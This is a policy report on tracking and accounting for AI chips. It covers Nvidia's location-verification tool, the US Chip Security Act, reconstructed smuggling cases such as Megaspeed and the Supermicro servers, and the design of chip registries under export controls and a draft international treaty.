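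Fleet Intelligence uses a small program on the customer's servers to collect data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. It combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate the chips' location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

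The tool was voluntary until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products were still where they belonged.

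Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 accelerators at the time. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than the tool covered. The new requirement should raise the number of chips covered, but it applies to customers that Nvidia can identify and wants to keep. A shell company that buys servers through a reseller may never install the software. Nvidia also runs the system itself, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

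### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

The committee's text would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The original version allowed 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that under the bill as Cotton introduced it, exporters would also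 have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

The bill would accept an audit or inventory at the buyer's site instead of delay measurements, or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. These options give air-gapped data centers a way to comply. Commentators disagree about who would choose the method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* welcomes the bill because companies could pick the method that suits them, but Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The difference matters because a seller free to choose might settle for an announced visit once a year. CSET would let companies use any method that meets its criteria at first, then have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

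Supporters argue that even imperfect checks would help. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that knowing where chips are would help BIS spend its limited resources on the most suspicious cases. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that without such checks, the government must choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Verifying location could let it allow more exports to trusted countries. This argument looks stronger since November 2026, when BIS imposed license requirements on five countries because of the risk of diversion.

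Nvidia worries most about losing its customers' trust. In 2025 Chinese authorities publicly questioned the security of its chips, and Nvidia replied that the chips contained no kill switches or back doors, meaning hidden ways to disable or enter a system. If foreign buyers believe that the US government can watch or control their chips, some may buy from Huawei instead.

The bill's defenders answer that a delay measurement reveals only an approximate location and cannot read data or switch a chip off. They also say that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the case by claiming that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, which may not reassure customers much.

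The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), also relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Since then Nvidia has made its own location software compulsory for some customers, which greatly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is still unknown whether tracking can withstand a well-funded smuggler.

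Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This limits how useful location checks are against renting, but not against smuggling, where the chip itself has moved.

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

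The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. It was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rehman expected the defense bill's final text during December. Even if that text includes the act, the Commerce Department could take until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

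## What the smuggling cases of 2023 to 2025 show

Nobody has run a full chip account yet, but the smuggling cases of 2023 to 2025 give a rough idea of how well one would have worked. In most of them, a company bought a known number of chips and declared where they would go, and someone later found a different number of chips or found them in a different place. The cases differ in which two records did not match, who noticed and how long that took.

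Many of the smuggling cases are still only allegations. In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 people charged in six chip smuggling investigations, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. Some defendants have pleaded guilty. The largest open discrepancy, at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had not led to any finding that the company broke the law. This uncertainty matters less for testing a system of records than it would in court, because a good check should flag missing chips, whatever the reason they are missing.

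### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. It became Nvidia's biggest buyer in Southeast Asia and rents computing power to customers including the Chinese group Alibaba. Chinese companies could legally rent chips located outside China at the time, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online.

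In late 2025 Bloomberg compared two records of Megaspeed's chips. According to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, the company imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 accelerators. More than half belonged to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia had visited data centers and catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks holding the equivalent of about 86,000 accelerators.

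136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000, or 37% of imports

This is the closest thing to a real reconciliation published for a large buyer. Routine errors cannot explain a gap this large. One American supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, and at that rate repairs would affect about 600 of 136,000 chips annually. An auditor with a list of the imported serial numbers could have found the problem quickly. If 37% of the chips were somewhere other than the catalogued sites, a random sample of seven serial numbers would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of those chips.

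But Bloomberg had data only on imports. A book inventory also subtracts the chips that the holder shipped out or retired, and without those figures, several innocent explanations remain possible.

Timing could explain part of the gap. In November 2025 alone, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth roughly $787 million, into Malaysia, according to trade records that Bloomberg later found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If those chips are in the import total and arrived after Nvidia's staff visited, they would account for about a third of the gap, leaving some 32,500 chips to explain.

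The chips may also have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. That is plausible, because a company that buys servers faster than it can find buildings and electricity for them has to store them. But Nvidia did not say how many chips it had found, so nobody can subtract them from the 50,000.

A third possibility is that the customs data count some chips twice. Megaspeed had subsidiaries in several countries, and a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to a sister company in Indonesia would appear in both countries' imports. An auditor could correct for this by subtracting exports from Malaysia or, better, by matching serial numbers. Both totals were also converted from servers and racks into chips, so a wrong assumption about how many chips a rack held could change either total.

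Megaspeed or Nvidia could document any of these explanations fairly easily. Warehouse receipts with serial numbers, a list of arrivals after the site visits and the export declarations for transfers between subsidiaries would probably settle most of the matter.

### How the Megaspeed account changed in 2026

Nvidia first responded to the reports by saying that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. An Nvidia spokesperson also said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to the aggregator Crypto News Navigator. However, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

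Later reporting made Nvidia's count look less reliable. Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If those two sites contributed to the 86,000, the real gap could be larger. But the operators may be mistaken, since Megaspeed's hardware could be in their buildings under the name of a subsidiary or another tenant. The physical count came from Nvidia, which had sold the chips, and nobody has published an independent one.

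A second discrepancy was in sales rather than stock. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, such as server builders, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 chips too low. Only serial numbers could show whether these are the same 50,000 chips that were missing from the site visits. They could be, because if Nvidia did not know that its partners had sold those chips to Megaspeed, its staff would have had no reason to look for them.

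The imports of November 2025 came after Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments gives the same month for Nvidia's "no sell" listing, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Nvidia has said that the Commerce Department let it send parts and replacements afterward, but that permission seems unlikely to cover 17,544 new chips. The chips may have come from another company's stock, since a server builder that already owns Nvidia chips can put them into a server and sell it to a customer that Nvidia no longer supplies. A chip registry could prevent such sales if builders had to enter the new owner's name before shipping and the registry rejected banned names.

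Megaspeed's records, which Reuters has seen, reportedly show $13.3 billion in Nvidia deals, nearly three times the $4.6 billion in imports that Bloomberg counted. *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) adds that $3.64 billion of this came in a single month from Apex, a company it links to Alibaba. The larger figure cannot simply replace Bloomberg's, because a deal may be an order that nobody filled, a resale of the same servers or a delivery to a country whose customs data Bloomberg did not use. An auditor would still want to know what became of each deal.

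Investigators suspected Megaspeed well before the press did. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its founder, Alice Huang, who left the company that August. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed still remained able to import chips for months.

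BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, only in November 2026. Its rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not assert that diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). As of December 1, the authorities had not established an export violation (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, November 13). Bloomberg's comparison has no entry for such shipments.

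Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could resolve the case if the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations and lets someone else check a sample. A total alone, from a firm Megaspeed is paying, would add little evidence.

For now, the gap is a very good reason to inspect but fairly weak evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI treats it that way in its smuggling model, where the number of Megaspeed's chips that reached China ranges from zero to 50,000.

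### A serial number in a loan filing

One rack in Shanghai is much stronger evidence than all these totals. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) bank loan. The filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026). Shipping such a rack to China requires a US license.

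Gigabyte at first declined to identify the buyer. Three days after the report appeared, it said it had traced the serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)). It did not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was one of its buyers. It said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

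A chip registry would make this kind of serial number matching routine, and here it worked quickly once someone had a number to look up. An investigator who knows the first buyer can ask for the rack, or for proof of who bought it next. But the number emerged only because the borrower needed a loan, about a year after the shipment. Gigabyte believed it had since made more small shipments to the same customer. US officials had not contacted the company about the rack by the time it spoke.

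The match does not prove that the borrower has the rack, because the serial number comes from a loan filing and a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it does not have. To be sure, someone would have to read the number in the data center and preferably challenge the chips. The match also does not implicate Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as ordinary business, and TechSpot reports no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to the site.

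Reuters found in Chinese central bank records that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money. The records listed much of it at the same Shanghai data center. Lenders want to know what they can seize if a borrower defaults, so they have a reason to ask for details that a smuggler would rather leave out. Loan filings are therefore useful to auditors, although a smuggler who knows this could stop borrowing against the equipment.

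Gigabyte says it required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. The written promises may help in a lawsuit, but they gave Gigabyte no way to notice that the rack had moved.

### The Supermicro servers

The largest case to reach an indictment is the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers through a Southeast Asian buyer, which the indictment calls Company-1. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 accelerators, half of them B200s, and that all the accelerators together had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s. Company-1 appears to be a different company from Megaspeed.

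The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though headlines sometimes treat it as the amount smuggled. The only quantity the indictment explicitly places in China is the $510 million worth of servers from spring 2025. That is about a fifth of the total, or roughly 16,000 chips at the average price that Epoch AI's figures imply. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value smuggled.

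One of the three people charged has pleaded guilty, and the allegations against the other two remain unproven. If the prosecution's account is right, the servers did reach Company-1, so the delivery records would have matched.

Checking whether the buyer had enough space and electricity to run its servers would probably have worked, because the indictment says that Company-1 could neither store nor use so many. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server needs up to about 14 kilowatts, and the H200 version about 10. Running 80,000 chips, half of each kind, therefore takes up to about 120 megawatts before cooling. A company with that much power has contracts with a utility or a landlord, and a sales department could ask to see them before accepting the next order. Failing the check would not prove diversion, because the buyer could be stockpiling for a future data center, but a visitor could easily verify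 that unused servers were piling up.

An inspection should have been more decisive, but an inspector who only counted machines or read stickers could have mistaken the alleged dummy servers for real ones. To tell the difference, the inspector would have had to switch some of them on.

Slow detection would still have been a problem. If servers worth half a billion dollars left within a few weeks, a quarterly balance would have shown them missing only after they had reached China. Half-yearly reports, like those BIS designed for approved data centers, could have shown the loss months later still. But the scheme allegedly ran for about two years and grew over time, so a good count in 2024 might have prevented most of it. According to Epoch AI, BIS placed a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public, which suggests that officials had noticed something without a chip registry.

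Other accounts describe smugglers who expected a visit. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, which was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia, which passed audits before someone shipped the chips onward. Neither story has been tested in court, but both concern the same weakness. A visit on the day of installation confirms that the chips arrived, but the owner can remove them the following week.

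### Front companies and false end users

In most of the smaller prosecutions, the buyer falsely stated who would use the chips. The seller's record of the sale in these cases is accurate except for the name of the end user.

Hao Global, a Texas company, ordered more than 7,000 Nvidia chips. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025, so this case rests on an admission. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, about a quarter of the number ordered. An auditor who recorded orders as receipts would have listed more than 5,000 additional chips as missing, although suppliers may never have delivered some of them. The book inventory should include only deliveries that both the supplier and the buyer confirm.

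The case also shows why accounting for chips has to begin before they reach the US border. A supplier's sale to a Texas company is domestic, so it produces no export filing. If the buyer then exports the chips under a false description, the first official record of their movement is false. A registry that listed the Texas company as owner from the day of purchase could at least have prompted someone to ask where the chips were.

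The Janford Realtor case, which US prosecutors brought in November 2025, has the same structure on a smaller scale. The charges concern 400 A100s, an older chip. A count of Janford's stock would have shown that they were missing, but an agency with few inspectors would be unlikely to start with a buyer of 400 chips. The company's name might have been a better clue, because a real-estate company has little use for 50 AI training servers.

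In early 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would use servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI's list has two entries that add up to the same amount, one for about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million and one for about 10,000 worth $250 million. These chip counts are estimates based on the value of the servers, so they are too imprecise to reconcile with other records.

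Singapore charged another executive in November 2026 over questionable purchases of 917 servers. It is unclear whether this case is related to the earlier one, or whether all the servers contained Nvidia chips. If each server held eight, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

Asking the receiver to confirm delivery could help detect frauds like these, provided that the seller finds the named end user's contact details independently. A company whose name had been used without its knowledge would reply that it had ordered nothing. But a front company would confirm that everything had arrived, so the seller or BIS would need to inspect the building.

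An indictment in Taiwan concerns 74 of the 130 servers in a buyer's order. A record that marks the whole order "complete" or "open" cannot show that only some of its servers were diverted. The seller needs a separate entry for each server, with its serial number and place of delivery. Otherwise, an inspector shown any of the other 56 might conclude that the whole order was accounted for.

### Fifty shipments in the trade data

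C4ADS searched trade data from Southeast Asia and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It did not need serial numbers or an informant to find them. Together, the shipments were worth about $13.4 million.

The average shipment was therefore worth $268,000, enough to buy about nine chips at $30,000 each, or roughly one server. All 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, less than a hundredth of Megaspeed's unexplained gap.

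C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so its search would have missed any that a sender declared as tea or toys. The descriptions of these 50 shipments were apparently accurate enough for researchers to recognize the product years later. An agency that compared the same data with export licenses each month might have spotted the route while it was still in use. It would have had to confirm the chip model and date of each shipment, because some Nvidia chips could lawfully go to China for part of 2023.

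Chinese procurement records also show that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers had no credentials as Nvidia suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. These records show where the chips ended up, while the shipping data cover an earlier stage, and without serial numbers nobody can tell whether any of the 56 chips were in the 50 shipments or trace them back to the company that released them.

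An earlier Reuters investigation, published in April 2024, found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro servers after the controls of November 2023. Reuters could not tell from the available documents whether the servers had been smuggled or were old stock that local resellers had bought before the rules changed. A registry with the date of each border crossing would have settled the question.

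### Which checks would have caught them

The table pairs each case with the check most likely to have exposed it. These pairings are judgments about how the checks would have performed, based partly on allegations that the accused dispute. Serial matching means checking an identifier found elsewhere against the seller's or registry's records.

| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Check most likely to work | Check likely to fail |
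|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Criminal investigation and trade blacklisting; no violation established | Independent physical count, with serial matching to rule out double counting | Receiver confirmation, since Megaspeed did import the chips |
| Shanghai rack | Gigabyte has traced it to a Malaysian customer | Serial matching | Written assurances from the buyer |
| Supermicro servers | Three people charged, one guilty plea | Capacity check, then a physical count of working chips | Receiver confirmation; a count of labels |
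| William's order | Allegation in press reports | Repeated physical counts | One visit at installation |
| Hao Global | Guilty plea | Physical count at the declared user's site | Export filings, if the sender described the goods falsely |
| Singapore servers, $390 million | Fraud charges | Receiver confirmation, if the named user was genuine | The supplier's own sales records |
| Taiwan, 74 of 130 servers | Indictment | Serial matching for each server | A record of the order as a whole |
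| Janford Realtor | US charges | Capacity check on a buyer with no evident need for the chips | Random inspections, which would rarely reach so small a buyer |
| C4ADS shipments | Research finding | Comparison of trade data with licenses | A search for chips under false descriptions |
| Chinese university purchases | Research finding | None, unless the contracts gave serial numbers | Checks at declared data centers |

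Physical counts and capacity checks would have helped most to detect diversion in the big cases, where the chips reached a real company before they disappeared. That is encouraging for export enforcement, because few buyers purchase tens of thousands of chips and BIS could visit them all. Receiver confirmation is cheaper, but it helps only when the receiver is honest. Serial matching is excellent for tracing where a chip came from once someone has found it, but poor for detecting that a chip is missing.

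Accountancy would have been least useful in three situations. It cannot stop a shell company that buys chips once, sends them abroad and closes before the next report is due, although it would preserve the name of the company's supplier. It can do little about chips that crossed the border before anyone recorded their serial numbers. And it would not have flagged the chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba, because renting a chip does not move it.

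The table also makes the checks look better than they are, because it includes only cases that were discovered. Investigators found a witness or a document that contradicted the official story, or reporters found a suspicious total. Smugglers whose paperwork was consistent are missing from the sample, and they are the most likely to have evaded an accounting system too.

Large cases are probably overrepresented as well. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Some sales inside China appear much smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of which sold dozens of chips a month, and one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. These sellers' chips may have come from a few large diversions or from many small ones that no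 prosecutor has noticed. A system designed around the known cases would concentrate on big cloud companies and might miss small diversions entirely.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, guided by estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because one arrest can reveal a seller's earlier deals. This can happen only if the seller, or someone the seller dealt with, kept records of those deals.

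## Covering older chips, rival producers and many states

A new chip registry would have to start with existing chips that nobody has counted. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company will ship another 5.9 million in 2026. Most chip owners have never had to declare their chips to any government.

### The opening inventory

An opening inventory normally comes from the previous count, but there is none when the accounts begin, so someone has to check the owners' first declarations against other evidence.

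Later balances will not reveal a mistake in the first one. Suppose a country has 1,050,000 chips, declares 1,000,000 and keeps the rest in an undeclared building. The next year it imports 200,000 more and declares them all. Its book inventory is 1,200,000, inspectors count 1,200,000 at the declared sites, and the account balances, as it will every year afterward. The 50,000 hidden chips are in neither the books nor the count. Finding them requires evidence from before the accounts began:

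chips to explain = chips delivered − chips re-exported − chips retired − chips declared

Several of these numbers are poor for older chips. Manufacturers probably know how many they sold, but resellers and owners had little reason to record what happened next. Smuggling makes even the delivery numbers uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of H100s smuggled into China at between 100,000 and 1 million.

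An amnesty could improve declarations by sparing owners punishment for how they got their chips if they registered them by a deadline. A company that had bought H100s from a smuggler would then have less reason to keep quiet. The draft agreement would add financial incentives. Governments could buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who moved theirs into a monitored data center. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them in secret.

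An amnesty suits a treaty better than export controls. Under export controls, BIS would be forgiving the diversion it is supposed to punish, and a Chinese owner would gain little by confessing to a US agency. Even under a treaty, some owners would not come forward, and each government would suspect the others of hiding chips.

Vendors' sales records provide a check that does not depend on the owner's honesty. An auditor could pick serial numbers from a vendor's 2023 sales and ask where each chip is now. A sample drawn from the owner's declaration would never include a chip the owner had left out. But many chips sold by the vendor will be hard to trace because a reseller has closed or an owner scrapped a server without keeping the paperwork. An auditor can't tell these chips from hidden ones without further evidence.

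Another option is consolidation, which means bringing chips into a limited number of declared sites by a deadline. Its main advantage is legal, because a large group of chips anywhere else after the deadline is itself a violation. Inspectors still have to find the chips, but they do not have to reconstruct how they got there.

The cheapest option is to register only new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. This is fairly reasonable for export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, less than 3% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. As production grows, the unregistered older chips will matter less to the balance of computing power between the United States and China.

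For a treaty that limits training, waiting is much riskier, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's total. Old chips also keep working. At the American supercomputing center that replaced 0.45% of its chips a year, about 98% would last five years at that rate. Companies retire chips mainly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and a secret government project could pay the higher electricity bill.

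Better algorithms would make the old chips more dangerous as well. According to the draft agreement, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 hidden H100s could train a model that would have needed 27,000 at the start. The agreement would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.

### What the 2025 draft agreement requires

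The most detailed published rules for a chip inventory under a treaty are in a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so.

The rules would apply to any group of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few individuals, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory, inventory them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would generally have to move their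 chips into shared buildings and use them over the internet.

Each country would also submit a register that gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

An appendix sets out a schedule for finding the clusters, starting with the largest. The agreement bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The table compares the schedule with how long a cluster of each size would take to reach that limit.

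| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach the training limit | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two columns match closely, so a cluster that authorities found on schedule would have had little chance to complete a banned run first. However, several small clusters could train a model together over a network, which would make the time for one cluster misleading.

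The schedule also conflicts with the 120-day deadline. Owners are supposed to report every covered cluster by about day 100, but according to the appendix, authorities are expected to need two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. The first registers would therefore be incomplete. Until the search ended, inspectors who found an unlisted cluster would have trouble telling an honest mistake from concealment.

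Transfers would need at least 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. If the chips crossed a border, the sending and receiving countries would both have to agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt. This is stricter than the rule Grunewald and Fist drafted for BIS, which would let owners report a transfer up to two months afterward. Advance notice would let inspectors count the chips before they leave and after they arrive.

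It would also complicate repairs. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day. The technical body would probably have to approve routine repairs in bulk and check them later. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified that they had been destroyed.

Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the custody of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would be less work than supervising every transfer. This method suits new chips much better than those in the opening inventory, because it tracks custody from the factory onward.

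### Chips from Chinese foundries

An account built on the records of TSMC and American vendors would leave out the chips that Chinese foundries make for Huawei and other Chinese companies. This could be the largest gap in the account under a treaty, but it hardly matters for export controls, because a chip made in China for a Chinese customer has not been diverted.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. That is a quarter of Nvidia's number, but the chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Together they provide about 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

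If China left even 1% of Huawei's 2026 output out of its declaration, the undeclared chips would amount to 8,800 H100e. A cluster of that size could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about 32 hours.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that competes with Huawei, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

Counting memory would be a weaker check on these chips than on Nvidia's. Epoch AI divides Huawei's output for 2026 by the memory that each chip uses:

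| Chip | Estimated units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably a slower Chinese memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips probably contain no HBM, so an auditor who estimated production from HBM deliveries would miss them. An earlier forecast shows how large the error could be. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. Their figure for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's, but Huawei seems to have got around the shortage by designing a chip that uses a different type of memory.

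Factory capacity is also a poor substitute for a count. Huawei's main foundry, SMIC, uses similar production lines for phone processors and AI chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. SMIC could move 5% of that capacity from phone processors to AI chips without the plant looking any different from outside. That would add 3,000 AI wafers a month, which at 60 dies each is 180,000 dies before any losses.

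A useful Chinese declaration would therefore have to include the number of wafers started for each design, the test results, and the number of dies in storage. That last number could be large. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for almost 1.5 million Ascend chips, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 because it lacked memory. If both figures were right, dies for roughly 700,000 chips were left over.

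The account would need a separate entry for unfinished chips. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If each chip takes eight months, a foundry that finishes a million chips a year has about 670,000 in production at any time. The account would omit all of these if China declared only finished chips.

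Inspectors could verify such a declaration only with access to the plants, including those that Huawei is building for itself. Under the draft agreement, any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China would have good reason to hesitate, because the United States restricts the machines that SMIC can buy, and an inspector who saw which machines SMIC depended on most would know which ones to restrict next.

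### Who would keep the accounts

BIS, the exporting companies or accredited auditors could keep the accounts for export controls. A treaty would probably need an international body as well. The ratings in this table are judgments.

| Account keeper | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export filings and US companies' records; needs foreign help for most site visits; none in Chinese plants | Independent of sellers, but not of US policy | Low |
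| Vendors | Excellent for their own sales, poor after a resale | Low, since they profit from the sales they would check | High |
| Accredited auditors | Whatever BIS or a sales contract gives them | Depends on who chooses and pays them | None yet, but could grow quickly |
| International body | Whatever its members agree to, possibly including Chinese plants | Potentially the highest | None yet |

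BIS has the legal authority but lacks the resources. By early December, Congress had not granted the $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a draft bill from November, lists $414.2 million for the agency, 8% less than the request.

The US government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely next step is another stopgap lasting until February or March. Such laws generally keep agencies at their existing funding, so BIS may have to wait until spring for any increase.

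Even the Senate's figure of $414.2 million is small for this job. If BIS spent all of that on the chips Nvidia ships in a year, it would have about $70 per chip, and it also has to enforce controls on many other products. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods in which private companies do much of the work.

Accredited auditors could do more of the checking, so BIS would not need to grow much. But if a cloud company could choose its own auditor, it might pick one that asks few questions. To prevent this, BIS could assign the auditors, charge the companies, and repeat some of the audits itself. Auditors would also need to see export filings, which are confidential, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could share them on a secure platform.

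Export controls would probably work best if vendors supplied serial numbers, auditors visited data centers, and BIS kept the registry and investigated discrepancies. But China would never accept BIS as the registry keeper for a treaty, just as the United States would not accept a Chinese ministry in that role.

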